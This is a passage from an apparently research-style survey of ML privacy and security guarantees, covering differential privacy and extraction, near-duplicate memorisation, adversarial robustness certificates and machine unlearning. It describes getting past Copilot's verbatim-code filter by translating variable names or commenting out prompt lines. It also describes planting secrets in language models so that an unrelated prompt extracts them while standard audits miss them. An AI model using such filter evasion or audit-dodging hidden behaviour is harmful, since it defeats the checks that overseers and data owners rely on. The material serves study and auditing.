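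The experiments used GPT-2, fine-tuned on the Enron emails, and Llama 3.1 8B, a model from Meta. In GPT-2, membership attacks that used the raw loss tended to identify the same texts that were easy to extract. Attacks that corrected for how predictable a text was matched extraction much less closely, and the most accurate membership attack matched it least. This partly explains why earlier researchers, who had used different attacks, disagreed about whether the risks of membership inference and extraction go together.

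The experiments with defences are less encouraging for DP. For Llama, combining instruction tuning with extra training against verbatim copying cut the share of book passages extractable at b = 32 from 20% to 0.4%. Limiting what the interface reveals cut it further, to 0.03%. DP training of GPT-2 also reduced extraction, but lowering ε did not reduce it by several orders of magnitude, and the benefit was weakest for ten-token passages. Liu and colleagues take this as a sign that the two kinds of risk differ. It would also fit their finding that some passages outside the training data were easy to extract, because no amount of noise can stop a model from producing text it could have predicted anyway.

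### How hard must a secret be to guess?

If DP fails to prevent extraction when a text is easy to guess, it should succeed when the text is hard enough to guess. Che and colleagues work out how hard. They measure this by *min-entropy*, H, which is the number of bits for which the single likeliest value of the secret has probability 2^−H. An attacker with m guesses and no access to the model succeeds with probability at most m × 2^−H. With δ = 0, a DP model can multiply this by at most e^ε. To keep the attacker's success at or below a chosen risk τ (tau), it is therefore enough that e^ε × m × 2^−H ≤ τ, or, taking logarithms,

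H ≥ ε·log₂(e) + log₂(m/τ).

The first term on the right is how many more bits the secret needs because the model is released, about 1.44 per unit of ε. The second is how many bits the secret would need even if nothing were released. Che and colleagues prove that the threshold is exact when all values of the secret are equally likely and τ is at most one half. Below the threshold, some DP algorithm leaks the secret with probability greater than τ.

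For the phone number, with one guess, a tolerated risk of 0.01 and ε = 2, the first term is 2.9 bits and the second is 6.6, so about 9.5 bits suffice. A random ten-digit number has 33.2 bits, well above the requirement. But if ten records contain the number, group privacy raises ε to 20 and the requirement to about 35.5 bits. The number falls short of this, so the certificate no longer applies, though the bound still caps the attacker's chance of success at 4.9%, nearly five times the tolerated risk. If the attacker already knows the area code, only seven random digits remain, or 23.3 bits. One copy still meets the requirement, but with ten copies the bound no longer limits the attacker's chance of success, as calculated earlier.

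The area code matters because H measures the uncertainty that remains given everything the attacker knows. Che and colleagues include in that knowledge the text before the secret and all the rest of the training data. If a second record paraphrases the first, they count the paraphrase as the attacker's prior knowledge, not as leakage by the model. In the single-record version of the game, a phone number that also appears in another record therefore has no entropy left, and the theorem gives no guarantee for it. This choice makes the theorem simpler but harder to apply, because a developer has to know what the rest of a huge collection of text reveals about each secret. Che and colleagues acknowledge that this is difficult to estimate.

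Many secrets also have too little entropy for the certificate to cover them. Whether Alice is getting divorced is a yes-or-no question, so the answer carries at most one bit, while the second term alone requires 6.6 bits at a risk of 0.01, whatever the value of ε. The certificate suits passwords, keys and account numbers much better than the personal matters people usually discuss in confidence.

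The result also identifies the cases in which Liu and colleagues found DP insufficient. If a system satisfies DP in Che and colleagues' game and still leaks a secret more often than τ, the secret must have been too easy to guess beforehand. The two papers' games differ, since one counts queries and the other counts final guesses, but Liu and colleagues' disclaimer clearly concerns secrets of this kind. The result does not affect the other half of their claim, that a model can resist extraction and still reveal who was in its data.

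These are worst-case limits, and training may do much better. Che and colleagues put up to eight copies of each of several made-up strings in the data used to fine-tune a small model, Pythia-410m, with DP at values of ε from 0.05 to 16. They measured no counterfactual memorisation beyond noise, and no extraction. Without DP, memorisation on the 0-to-1 scale rose from 0.007 for one copy to 0.552 for eight. So DP did protect repeated strings, including at settings where the theorem no longer guaranteed anything. But one small model is weak evidence for a general rule, so developers would have to test their own models.

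### What the tests miss

Many audits for memorisation use the loss or something computed from it, so they depend only on the probability a model assigns to each token of a text given the tokens before it. They may therefore miss a secret that the model reveals in response to an unrelated prompt.

Che and colleagues built models with this flaw by planting secrets in two open models of about 1.5 billion parameters. The opening of the secret's own document would not bring the secret out, but a different prompt recovered it word for word on at least 98% of attempts. The standard extraction test found essentially nothing. For secrets of one or two tokens, the strongest of the usual membership tests detected between 8% and 23%, at a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of texts that were never planted. Detection improved as secrets got longer, reaching 94% or more at sixteen tokens. A test that trains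 comparison models, which needs much more computation, detected every secret, but a party that also controls how customers reach the model can defeat that test too. Liu and colleagues' rank-based estimate should also miss the secret if an auditor ran it only on the secret's own document.

They also built the reverse case. A loss-based test perfectly separated the planted texts from unseen ones, but a list of sixteen candidates contained the right text in only one of sixteen trials. An auditor relying on the loss would have flagged secrets that attackers could rarely recover.

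These models are contrived, and only someone who controls the training can produce the clean separation. When Che and colleagues trained a model on the secret's own document in the ordinary way, the loss-based scores gave a strong signal, as they should. The blind spot matters most when the party under audit has a reason to cheat. It is less worrying for accidental memorisation, though Che and colleagues point out that odd prompts have also drawn training text out of commercial chatbots whose makers planted nothing.

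Extraction tests can also make a valid guarantee look false. Auditors often plant made-up secrets, known as *canaries*, and treat a successful extraction as proof that a DP claim is false. In one of Che and colleagues' experiments, the release satisfied its guarantee, yet an attacker recovered a canary with 2.5 bits of min-entropy in 41% of attempts. With a random 10-bit canary, the rate was 1%. The attacker recovered the first canary mostly by guessing, so its recovery was no evidence against the guarantee.

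### Near-copies in the training data

The copies discussed so far are exact, and the obvious way to avoid the ten-copy problem is to delete nine of the ten. Developers routinely remove duplicates, mostly because it makes training more efficient. One common method removes any run of 50 or more tokens that occurs elsewhere in the data.

Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024), in *Mosaic Memory*, tested whether models also learn from inexact copies. They fine-tuned a 1.3-billion-parameter model on 100 books, hiding ten versions of a made-up 100-token passage in each, and ran a membership attack on the original passages. The table shows the attack's AUC, the probability that it ranks a passage from the training data above an unseen one, where random guessing would score 0.5.

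| Versions of the passage in the book | AUC |
|---|---|
| Ten exact copies | 0.90 |
| The original and nine copies with 4 tokens replaced | 0.87 |
| The original and nine copies with 32 tokens replaced | 0.68 |
| The original only | 0.59 |

The second and third rows differ from the last, so inexact copies count too. Four replacements barely reduced the attack's success, but they were enough to get the copies past the 50-token rule when Shilov and colleagues spaced them evenly.

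A larger study, *The mosaic memory of large language models* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2026), measured the effect of altered copies relative to exact ones. Across four models, a copy with a tenth of its tokens replaced contributed about 60 to 65% as much to memorisation as an exact copy, and one with half its tokens replaced contributed 13 to 19% as much. Paraphrases contributed 13 to 34% as much, apparently more because they shared words with the original than because they shared its meaning. Extraction followed a similar pattern to membership inference.

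Near-copies are also common in real data. Shilov and colleagues searched SlimPajama, a public training set whose makers had already removed near-identical documents, for near-copies of passages that occurred about 1,000 times. Each passage had about 4,000 additional near-copies within 14 edits. Applying the 50-token rule would still have left an average of 2,500 near-copies within 20 edits of each passage. They deliberately chose heavily repeated passages, so these figures do not describe typical text, let alone typical secrets. One of their examples is a series of Wikipedia articles on French communes that follow the same template.

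Under a DP guarantee, each near-copy is a separate record. If someone posts the same advertisement on ten sites, changing a few words each time, their phone number appears in ten records, and exact deduplication may leave all ten in place. A developer who calculates the certificate for one copy will get 9.5 bits, when the correct figure for all ten is 35.5.

### Filters that block exact copies

Developers can also check a model's output without changing the model. GitHub's programming assistant Copilot had an option to block suggestions that matched public code over roughly 150 characters. Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, tested this option on a famous function from the video game Quake III. Given the function's opening lines, Copilot did not complete it. When they translated the variable names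 in the prompt into French, Copilot produced the rest of the function with French names. It also produced the original code when each line of the prompt began with a comment symbol.

Since GitHub had not published its filter, Ippolito and colleagues built a stricter one. Before the model adds a token, the filter checks whether that token would complete a run of n tokens found in the training data. If so, the model must choose another, which guarantees that the output contains no such run. Even without specially crafted prompts, models still produced their training text with small changes, such as a misspelling, different spacing, or "&" in place of "and". When the filter rules out the most likely token, the model takes the next most likely, which is often a trivial variant, then continues the memorised text.

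The guarantee holds, but blocking exact copies is a poor surrogate for preventing the harm. It is necessary, since an exact copy leaks the text, but it is far from sufficient. A filter that looks for runs of ten tokens will also miss short secrets, such as a five-token phone number, if the words around them differ from those in the training text.

Ippolito and colleagues also found up to twice as many memorised passages in ordinary, unfiltered output when they used a standard measure of word overlap instead of exact matching. They warned that their cut-off for overlap was rough and that a human judge might not agree with every case.

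### Putting near-copies into the definition

The natural fix is to count near-copies as successful extractions. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) defines the risk for a passage as the total probability of every continuation within a fixed number of edits of the true one. For a passage from *The Great Gatsby*, one Llama model produced the exact continuation with probability 14%. Adding the probabilities of two close variants brought the total to 36%.

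A 50-token passage has more than a trillion variants with up to two tokens replaced, too many to check individually. Sampling can take around 100,000 attempts per passage to reliably estimate the chance that a model produces one of them. Cooper and colleagues instead track the most probable partial continuations at each step, then add up the probabilities of those that end close enough to the target. This gives a lower bound with about as much computation as 20 samples. On Wikipedia text, the method raised the measured share of extractable passages for the model OLMo 2 32B from 1.42% to 2.57%. When other models or texts are included, some passages went from no measured risk to over 85%.

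Widening the definition makes it easier to mistake a good prediction for memorization. *Extractable Memorization from First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026), a second paper from an overlapping team, addresses this by running the same test on similar text from after the model's training data ended. A passage now counts as part of the training data if the data contains anything within the chosen edit distance of it, so the comparison text must have no near-copies in the data either.

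OLMo 2 32B reproduced 7.54% of the ten-token Wikipedia endings in its training data. The false-positive rate, measured on comparison text, was 1.84%, or about 24% of the apparent successes. For 50-token endings, the reproduction rate was 0.74% and the false-positive rate was 0.04%. Short matches are therefore weak evidence of memorisation without such a comparison.

They then call a passage *extractably memorised* only if its probability is higher than the comparison text can explain and an attacker can, with high probability, obtain it within a realistic number of attempts. By the first condition alone, with a later novel by the same author as the comparison text, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*. Within 100,000 attempts per passage, however, an attacker could expect to extract only 12.3% of the book word for word, or 18.7% allowing five edits. The least probable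 passages that still counted as memorised would each take about 3 × 10^21 attempts to extract, which at a thousand attempts a second is nearly seven times the age of the universe.

This definition works better for novels than for phone numbers. With a tolerance of five edits, a phone number with one wrong digit counts as a reproduction of the training text, even though dialing it wouldn't reach the right person. The correct number spelled out in words doesn't count, because almost every token differs.

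## Does robustness inside a norm ball make a system secure?

Research on the security of image classifiers uses a numerical distance between two images to stand in for whether a person would see the same thing in both. This distance can mislead, just as counting wrong digits makes a phone number with one error look almost right.

An *adversarial example* is an input that an attacker has designed to make a model err. Goodfellow (2018), who coined the term, prefers this broad definition in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*. He includes his own photograph of an apple in a mesh bag, which a leading vision model tagged only as "material". Most researchers have used the term more narrowly, for inputs like those that Christian Szegedy and colleagues made in 2013. They altered correctly classified images so slightly that people saw no difference, yet the classifier changed its answer. This discovery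 led to a surrogate for security, the requirement that no small change to an image should change the classifier's answer. It was meant to prevent attacks such as making a self-driving car misread a road sign or getting a banned person past a face-recognition camera.

### Measuring a small change

To a classifier f, a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 numbers, three for each pixel. Each number is a brightness level from 0 to 255, which researchers usually rescale to run from 0 to 1. An attacker adds a list of changes, δ, and the size of δ is its *ℓ_p norm*:

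‖δ‖_p = (|δ₁|^p + |δ₂|^p + … + |δ_d|^p)^(1/p),

where d is the length of the list. With p = 2 this is ordinary straight-line distance. As p grows, the largest single change matters more and more, and the ℓ_∞ norm is simply the largest change to any one number. A *norm ball* of radius ε around an image x contains every image within distance ε of x.

The standard objective is to minimise the *robust error*,

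E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of 1{f(x + δ) ≠ y} ],

where the average, E, runs over images x with correct labels y. The expression in braces counts as 1 if the classifier gets the altered image wrong and 0 otherwise. An image therefore counts as an error if even one change within the ball produces a wrong answer. *Robust accuracy* is the share of images with no such change.

Engineers usually pursue this objective by *adversarial training*. For each training image, a program searches for a change that makes the model's answer worse, and the model then learns from the altered image with its original label. The search uses a gradient, as training does, but it adjusts the pixels and keeps the model fixed.

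Finding the worst change in the ball is computationally intractable in general, so researchers report accuracy against the best attacks they have. These scores can be much too high. According to Gilmer and colleagues, three papers had together shown by 2018 that 18 proposed defences were weaker than reported. One of the three, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, circumvented seven of the nine defences that a leading conference had accepted that year. Some defences deny the attacker's program a useful gradient without removing the model's errors, so a different attack can still find them. It is a warning sign when a defence seems to do better against a stronger attacker than against a weaker one, because the stronger attacker can copy the weaker.

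The 18 defences were less robust inside the norm ball than claimed, so their failure is little evidence about whether that robustness would have prevented any harm.

Scores have since become more reliable. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests every defence with the same four attacks. Its track with the most models uses CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, and lets the attacker change each pixel's colour values by up to 8 levels out of 255. A 2019 model used in RobustBench's instructions has a robust accuracy of 59.53%, meaning it classifies that share of photographs correctly under attack. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports a robust accuracy of 75.28% for the leading model and an average of 53.44% across all 98 models, the newest of which date from 2024. The leading model classifies 93.6% of unaltered photographs correctly, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary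 classifier.

### A certificate from random noise

A *certificate* is a proof that a classifier's answer is constant throughout a norm ball, so no cleverer attack can overturn it. The method that first made certificates practical for large photographs is *randomised smoothing*. Mathias Lécuyer and colleagues proved an early version using inequalities from differential privacy. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, then proved the largest radius that the method can justify. It works as follows:

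1. Train an ordinary classifier f on images with random noise added to every number. The noise comes from a bell curve with standard deviation σ.
2. Define a new classifier g, whose answer on an image x is the class that f is most likely to give to a noisy copy of x.
3. To certify g's answer on x, run f on 100 noisy copies and take the most common class, A, as the candidate.
4. Run f on 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count how many it labels A. From this count, calculate a lower limit p_A on the true probability of A, using a method that overstates it at most 0.1% of the time.
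5. If p_A is one half or less, decline to answer. Otherwise, take p_B = 1 − p_A as an upper limit for every other class, and return A together with the radius R.

The radius, in the ℓ_2 norm, is

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a fraction p of the curve below it. Suppose σ is 0.5, p_A is 0.99 and p_B is 0.01. Then Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33, so R = 0.25 × 4.65, or about 1.16.

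The proof considers the worst classifier consistent with these probabilities. The noisy copies form a cloud centred on x, with 99% of the cloud in the region that f labels A. An attacker who moves x moves the whole cloud. The move pushes the most copies out of A's region if the region's boundary is flat and perpendicular to the move. For 99% of the cloud to be on A's side, such a boundary must be 2.33 standard deviations from the centre, a distance of 2.33 × 0.5 = 1.16. Any shorter move leaves more than half the cloud on A's side, so g still outputs A. The argument doesn't depend on the internals of f, so it works for a neural network of any size.

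Accuracy falls as the certified radius grows. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, Cohen and colleagues' best classifier for radius 0.5 was both correct and certified on 49% of test images. At radius 3 the best figure was 12%, and that classifier needed so much noise that it was right on only 44% of unaltered images. Each certificate took 110 seconds to compute.

### The size of a one-pixel shift

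A radius of 1.16 is small. If the change is spread evenly over all 150,528 numbers, each can change by at most 1.16/√150,528, or about 0.003, which is about three quarters of one brightness level. An attacker who changes every number by one full level out of 255 makes a change of ℓ_2 size 1.52, which the certificate does not cover.

Suppose an image that is black on the left and white on the right is shifted one pixel to the right. One column of 224 pixels turns from white to black, so 672 numbers change by 1 each. This change has size √672, or 25.9, about 22 times the certified radius. A typical photograph has softer edges but many more of them. If its neighbouring pixels differ by a root mean square of 10 levels, the shift has size 15.2, still 13 times the radius. A one-pixel shift would stay inside the ball only if the image were almost blank.

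The classifier may well get the shifted image right, but the certificate cannot guarantee it. Cohen and colleagues proved that for any change larger than R, some classifier f with the same p_A and p_B would make g change its answer, so certifying a larger radius requires knowing more about f.

Changing to another norm brings similar problems. *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) gives a rule for converting between norms, under which an ℓ_2 certificate of radius R covers ℓ_∞ changes only up to R/√d. That is the same three quarters of a level, while the ImageNet track of RobustBench allows the attacker 4 levels. Rotations and shifts are likely to fall outside the ball in any of the usual norms.

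### Attackers who don't need to be subtle

Robustness inside even a tiny norm ball would be useful if attackers had to stay inside the ball. In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues examined whether any attackers face that constraint, sorting them by the inputs they are free to submit.

| Attacker's options | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable change | A given input, altered so that nobody could tell | None found |
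| Content-preserving change | A given input, altered in any way that keeps its content | Pirated boxing match; intimate photo posted to harass someone |
| Non-suspicious input | Anything that a person would take for a real input | Disguise worn past guards and a face-recognition camera |
| Content-constrained input | Anything that delivers a certain payload | Spam; malware |
| Unconstrained input | Anything at all | Face shown to a stolen phone to unlock it |

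In most papers on defences, the attacker received a randomly chosen image and could make any change up to a fixed ℓ_p size. These rules come closest to the first row, for which Gilmer and colleagues could not find a convincing real case. Subtlety often helps an attacker, for instance by delaying discovery, but an attacker who cannot make a subtle change can usually make an obvious one instead.

The most common example in the papers was a stop sign with tiny alterations that make self-driving cars ignore it. Gilmer and colleagues point out that someone who wants to cause a crash can put a bag over the sign or knock it down. Both methods work every time, in any light, and require no knowledge of machine learning. Stop signs also blow over in the wind, so designers already have to make cars safe when a sign is missing.

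Gilmer and colleagues also tested a defence against attackers from the second row of the table. At the time it was the best defence for MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and nobody had broken it inside its ℓ_∞ ball of radius 0.3. When they altered only the background, leaving the digit easy to read, the defended model misclassified every image. A cruder attack, which used no knowledge of the model, drew a line across the image at a random angle and typically found an error within about six tries.

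An attacker may not need to alter any images. They can submit ordinary ones until the classifier gets one wrong, which Gilmer and colleagues call the *test set attack*. Adversarial training often makes this easier, because it tends to increase errors on ordinary images. By Bunzel's figures, the RobustBench leader is wrong on 6.4% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images, so an attacker who submits ten at random has a 48% chance of at least one error, compared with 5% against the best ordinary classifier. These two classifiers differ in more than their training, but where Bunzel could compare CIFAR-10 models in the same RobustBench track with ordinary models of exactly the same design, the robust models were still 7.9 percentage points less accurate on average.

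Goodfellow, a co-author of Gilmer and colleagues' paper, disagreed with the others about how much ordinary errors matter. He argued that an attacker cares whether errors are easy to find and repeat, which an average over ordinary images does not measure. He suggested choosing a model based on how often one expects attacks. He calculated that one ImageNet defence was worth using only if at least 7.1% of inputs were adversarial. The same calculation for today's CIFAR-10 leader gives about 7.3%, assuming that the ordinary classifier gets every attacked image wrong. Both calculations assume that all errors are equally harmful and that attackers stay inside the ball. If attackers knock over the sign instead, the defence lowers accuracy on ordinary images without preventing any attacks, however frequent they are.

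### Provably constant where the right answer changes

All of these attacks avoid the certificate by leaving the ball. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) attacked certified classifiers from inside the ball, by changing what the image shows while the classifier's answer stays the same. For example, if a few altered pixels turn a 3 into a 5 and the classifier still answers "3", its answer is wrong even though it is robust to the change.

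They tested a classifier for MNIST digits with a certified accuracy of 87% at an ℓ_∞ radius of 0.4. This means that for 87% of test images, the classifier provably gives the correct label however an attacker changes the pixels, as long as no pixel changes by more than 0.4. Pixel values range from 0 to 1, so this is a large allowance. At a radius of 0.5, an attacker could turn any image entirely mid-grey. The balls around a 3 and a 5 would then both contain that grey image, and no classifier could label it both 3 and 5.

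Their automated attack starts from a test image and searches the training data for the closest image of another digit, allowing for small rotations and shifts. It then moves the test image towards that one as far as the limit permits. Tramèr and colleagues made 100 images this way. One of the team also altered 50 images by hand, in an image editor that enforced the limit. Forty people then labelled the digits in a mixture of altered and untouched images. At least 70% of the people agreed on a new digit for 37% of the automated images and 88% of the handmade ones.

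The classifier gave the original label on 96% of the automated images, as its certificate guarantees. It agreed with the people on 63% of those images but only 12% of the handmade ones, about as often as random guessing. The proof was correct, but it concerned the original labels, many of which were wrong for the images after the attack.

Defences also made this kind of error more common. When automated changes to an image had altered its meaning for people, an undefended classifier gave the new label 51% of the time, while a defence with a reported robust accuracy of 60% at the same radius gave it 8% of the time. When Tramèr and colleagues trained models against larger and larger changes, agreement with people fell as the radius grew. Even models trained with radii below 0.1 did worse than the undefended one, so choosing a small radius did not fully solve the problem.

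On MNIST, a norm ball of radius 0.4 looks safer than it is, partly because the dataset contains only neat, centred digits. In Goodfellow's comparison, which left out the 1s, even the closest pair from different classes differed by 0.76 at some pixel. But people can also recognise many images that lie between the digits in the dataset.

A better measure of distance would help, but a perfect one is out of reach. If a distance always placed images of the same class closer together than images of different classes, anyone could classify a new image without error by finding the nearest labelled one. Building such a distance is therefore as hard as building the perfect classifier it was meant to help build.

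It is less clear how far this matters beyond digits. Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because it was the only vision task on which anyone had achieved robustness to large changes. For photographs, they cite examples where a change of 16 levels out of 255 makes a cat look like a print on a shower curtain, and a change of 25 levels reliably misleads people about CIFAR-10 images. The benchmarks allow changes of only 8 levels on CIFAR-10 and 4 on ImageNet, which probably leave the correct label the same in most cases.

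### Certified mistakes

A wrong answer can also receive a certificate. The certification procedure in randomised smoothing never uses the correct label. As Cullen and colleagues stress, it measures only how far an image is from a change of answer. They give the example of a classifier that ignores its input and always favours the same class, with probability 0.75. With σ = 0.5, the formula gives a radius of 0.34 around every image. On CIFAR-10, where the ten classes are equally common, this classifier would be right a tenth of the time.

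Benchmarks don't count certificates for wrong answers, because they check each answer against a known label. A company that runs a classifier on its customers' images has no such labels, and it cannot tell whether an image was altered before it arrived. An attacker who moves an image well beyond the certified radius, deep into the region of a wrong class, can get the wrong answer certified. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) measures the strength of an attack by the size of the ball around the altered image that smoothing certifies as the wrong class.

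If the image the company received has a certified radius of 1.16, and the attacker changed the original by less than that, the company can still conclude that the original lies inside the ball and would have got the same answer. The attack therefore did not change the answer, though the answer may have been wrong all along. But the company cannot check the size of the change without the original image. The guarantee holds only if the change is smaller than the radius, and the attacker chooses how large a change to make.

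Cullen and colleagues add that certificates can help attackers by showing them where no adversarial example can be, so they advise showing certificates only to trusted users. They accept the objection that partial protection is better than none, but expect people to over-trust a "guarantee" and neglect other defences. This is plausible, though they offer no measurements of how buyers or engineers respond to certificates. The objection still seems right for a system whose operators know what the certificate covers and keep their other defences.

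### What attackers do

The unrealistic examples in the papers would matter much less if many attackers made small, computed changes to pixels. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or the use of gradients.

They then obtained data from a security company that uses deep learning to detect phishing sites, which imitate real sites to steal passwords. In July 2022, the detector could not confidently classify 9,000 phishing pages and passed them to human experts. Most were unlike anything in its training data. The researchers looked at a small sample of the rest and found tricks known for decades.

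A 2021 contest gave similar evidence. Teams had to get phishing pages past a detector whose workings they could not see, using as few attempts as possible. The winners needed 320 attempts and the third-place team needed 608, and both teams relied only on their knowledge of phishing.

Attackers also face more than a single classifier. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam filter as a series of layers that each combine machine learning with other methods. The first layers block mass attempts, including the repeated probing that many published attacks need. Deep learning is used mainly in the last layer, which few events reach. The system also delays its response, so a spammer gets little feedback.

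This evidence has gaps. The 9,000 doubtful pages would not include a phishing page that fooled the detector completely, and unnoticed attacks go unreported. Apruzzese and colleagues concede in their talk slides that they cannot yet prove the claim in their title. More recent work has not overturned that claim, at least for systems that detect intruders on computer networks. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade such a system. It adds that outsiders cannot see the system's gradients and that the system is not designed to answer outsiders' queries.

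Hidden gradients are a weaker barrier to attacks on image classifiers. Attackers can build their own models and find changes that fool them, and the same changes often fool the target. Goodfellow reports an experiment by Liu and colleagues (2016) with five image classifiers, in which images designed to fool four of them also fooled the fifth at least 94% of the time. A skilled and motivated attacker could therefore carry out this attack. However, the changes in that experiment averaged about 17 levels out of 255, far outside the ball that defences for such photographs usually aim to protect.

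For many uses, the threat may not justify the drawbacks of a defence. Raff, Benaroch and Farris argue that most real applications may have no immediate need for robust models, because other design choices can remove the risk without reducing accuracy.

### Is it at least necessary?

In a 2018 lecture, Goodfellow called the norm ball a toy game for basic research and "not a current, applied security problem". Researchers cannot ask people to label every altered image, so they assume that images close to a labelled one have the same label, which lets a computer do the scoring. On this view, a robust classifier might still be insecure. But a classifier that an invisible change can fool is presumably insecure too, which would make robustness in a norm ball necessary for security, though far from sufficient.

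The answer depends on what "secure" means. Suppose it means that the classifier correctly labels every image people can recognise. Let ε*(x) be the size of the smallest change to an image x that changes its correct label. Within a ball around x of radius less than ε*(x), the correct label stays the same, so a classifier that is always right must be robust. In a larger ball, the correct label changes somewhere, so a robust classifier must get some images wrong. A radius of 0.4 is larger than ε*(x) for many MNIST images, while the benchmark radii for photographs are probably smaller than ε*(x) in most cases. No single radius suits every image, because a small change can erase a small object but not a large one.

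If "secure" means that the harm does not happen, the classifier is only one part of the system. Even when an attacker can make only tiny changes to a given image, whether robustness is necessary depends on the rest of the system. It is necessary if a website blocks banned photographs with a classifier and nothing else, because an attacker who finds a tiny change that fools the classifier gets the photograph through. In other systems, the classifier can fail without the harm following. A car that can safely cross a junction where the stop sign has blown over may also cross safely if it misreads the sign, and a spammer who fools one layer of Facebook's filter still has to get past the others.

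Where robustness is necessary, it must hold for every image the attacker might use, but the benchmark reports an average. An attacker who can alter ten randomly chosen images within the ball, and needs only one to get past the model, succeeds 99.4% of the time against the 2019 model and 94% of the time against today's leader. Progress on the benchmark has done more to stop an attacker who has only one image, whose chance of success has fallen from 40% to 25%. But that attacker must also be unable to choose another image or make a larger change, and Gilmer and colleagues could not find a real example of those conditions.

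## Does passing an unlearning test mean the information is gone?

*Machine unlearning* means changing a trained model so that it no longer reflects certain training data. Researchers began studying it largely because of privacy law. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), often called the right to be forgotten, lets people demand that a company erase their personal data, with some exceptions. A company can easily delete a row from a database, but it can't do the same with a model, because training blends every record into the same large set of numbers.

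More recently, researchers have also tried to make language models forget dangerous subjects, such as how to make biological weapons. The surrogate for this is usually a low score on a fixed set of questions, whereas for deleted records it is resemblance to a model that never saw them.

### Retraining without the record

The obvious way to remove a record is to delete it from the training data and train a new model from scratch. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) based a definition of unlearning on this idea in *Machine Unlearning*. Let D be a dataset without a certain person's record, and D′ the same dataset with it. Training is partly random, for instance in the order of the examples, so one dataset can produce many different models, each with some probability. An unlearning method achieves *retrain equivalence* if training on D′ and then unlearning the record produces each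 possible model with exactly the same probability as training on D does.

The definition compares probabilities because comparing two particular models would prove little. Training twice on the same data usually produces different models, and training on different data can produce the same one.

Methods that meet the definition without retraining everything go by the name of *exact unlearning*. The best-known is Bourtoule and colleagues' sharded training:

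1. Divide the data at random into *shards*, with each record in only one shard.
2. Divide each shard into slices. Train a separate model on each shard, adding one slice at a time and saving a copy of the model before each addition.
3. To answer a query, let the models vote.
4. To delete a record, find the model that used it, go back to the copy saved before the record's slice, and retrain from there without the record.

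The other models were never trained on the record, so they can stay as they are. The guarantee follows from how the system works, and nobody has to measure what information the models retain.

With 20 shards of 50 slices each, one deletion can be up to 510 times faster than full retraining, but the advantage shrinks as requests accumulate. In Bourtoule and colleagues' experiments with this setup, eight deletions from a dataset of shopping records were 4.63 times faster than retraining, and 18 deletions from a set of house-number photographs were 2.45 times faster. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points in both cases. On ImageNet, 39 deletions were only 1.36 times faster. A small speedup is expected there, since 39 requests at random would hit about 17 of the 20 shards.

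Sharding also reduced accuracy much more on ImageNet, because each model was trained on only a twentieth of the data. The share of photographs whose correct class was among the system's top five predictions fell by 19 percentage points. Starting from models already trained on other data reduced the drop to about two points, but the guarantee would then not cover any personal data used in that earlier training.

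Developers of large language models rarely use sharding. It needs a special training process and far more storage, as Lizzo and Heck (2026) explain in *Unlearning in LLMs*. A developer also has to choose it before training starts, so it cannot help with a model already trained without it.

### Certified removal

Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, relaxed the requirement from "exactly the same" to "nearly the same". Let A be the training algorithm and M a method for removing a record x from the trained model. M performs *ε-certified removal* if, for every dataset D, record x and set T of possible models,

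e^−ε ≤ Pr[M(A(D), D, x) ∈ T] / Pr[A(D∖x) ∈ T] ≤ e^ε,

where D∖x is the dataset without x. At ε = 0, this is retrain equivalence.

The formula looks like the one for DP, but here the first model has trained on the record and then had it removed. If a model already satisfies DP, its owner can satisfy certified removal at the same ε by ignoring the deletion request, since the record never had much influence on the model. Bourtoule and colleagues don't count this as unlearning because the record can still have a small influence.

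Certified removal is also possible without DP. A nearest-neighbour classifier labels a new example by looking up the most similar one it has stored. It is not differentially private, but its owner can remove a record perfectly by deleting it.

A model's weights can be very close to those of a model retrained without a record and still reveal that the record was in the training data. Guo and colleagues give the example of a linear model with one weight for each record, where the weight is exactly zero if the record is absent. A method that shrinks the weight to 0.0001 gets very close to the retrained model, but anyone who sees the 0.0001 knows that the record was there.

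Their own method hides such traces with noise. During training, the owner adds a random term to the loss, the quantity that training minimises. When a deletion request arrives, a single step moves the weights to roughly where they would be without the record. A theorem gives an upper limit on the remaining error, and the owner chooses enough noise at the start to hide an error of that size. But the errors add up, so ε grows with each deletion and the owner eventually has to retrain. The proof also relies on the simple shape of a linear model's loss, and the loss of a deep neural network doesn't have that shape.

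### One model, two histories

If a company says its model has unlearned someone's record, nobody can confirm this from the model alone, because training with or without the record can produce the same model. Thudi, Jia and colleagues showed this in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021).

They compare the problem to a castle built from borrowed Lego bricks. If one friend asks for a brick back and another has lent an identical one, the castle would look the same with either. The bricks correspond to the batches of examples behind each training update. An update depends only on the average of the batch's gradients, and two different batches can have nearly the same average.

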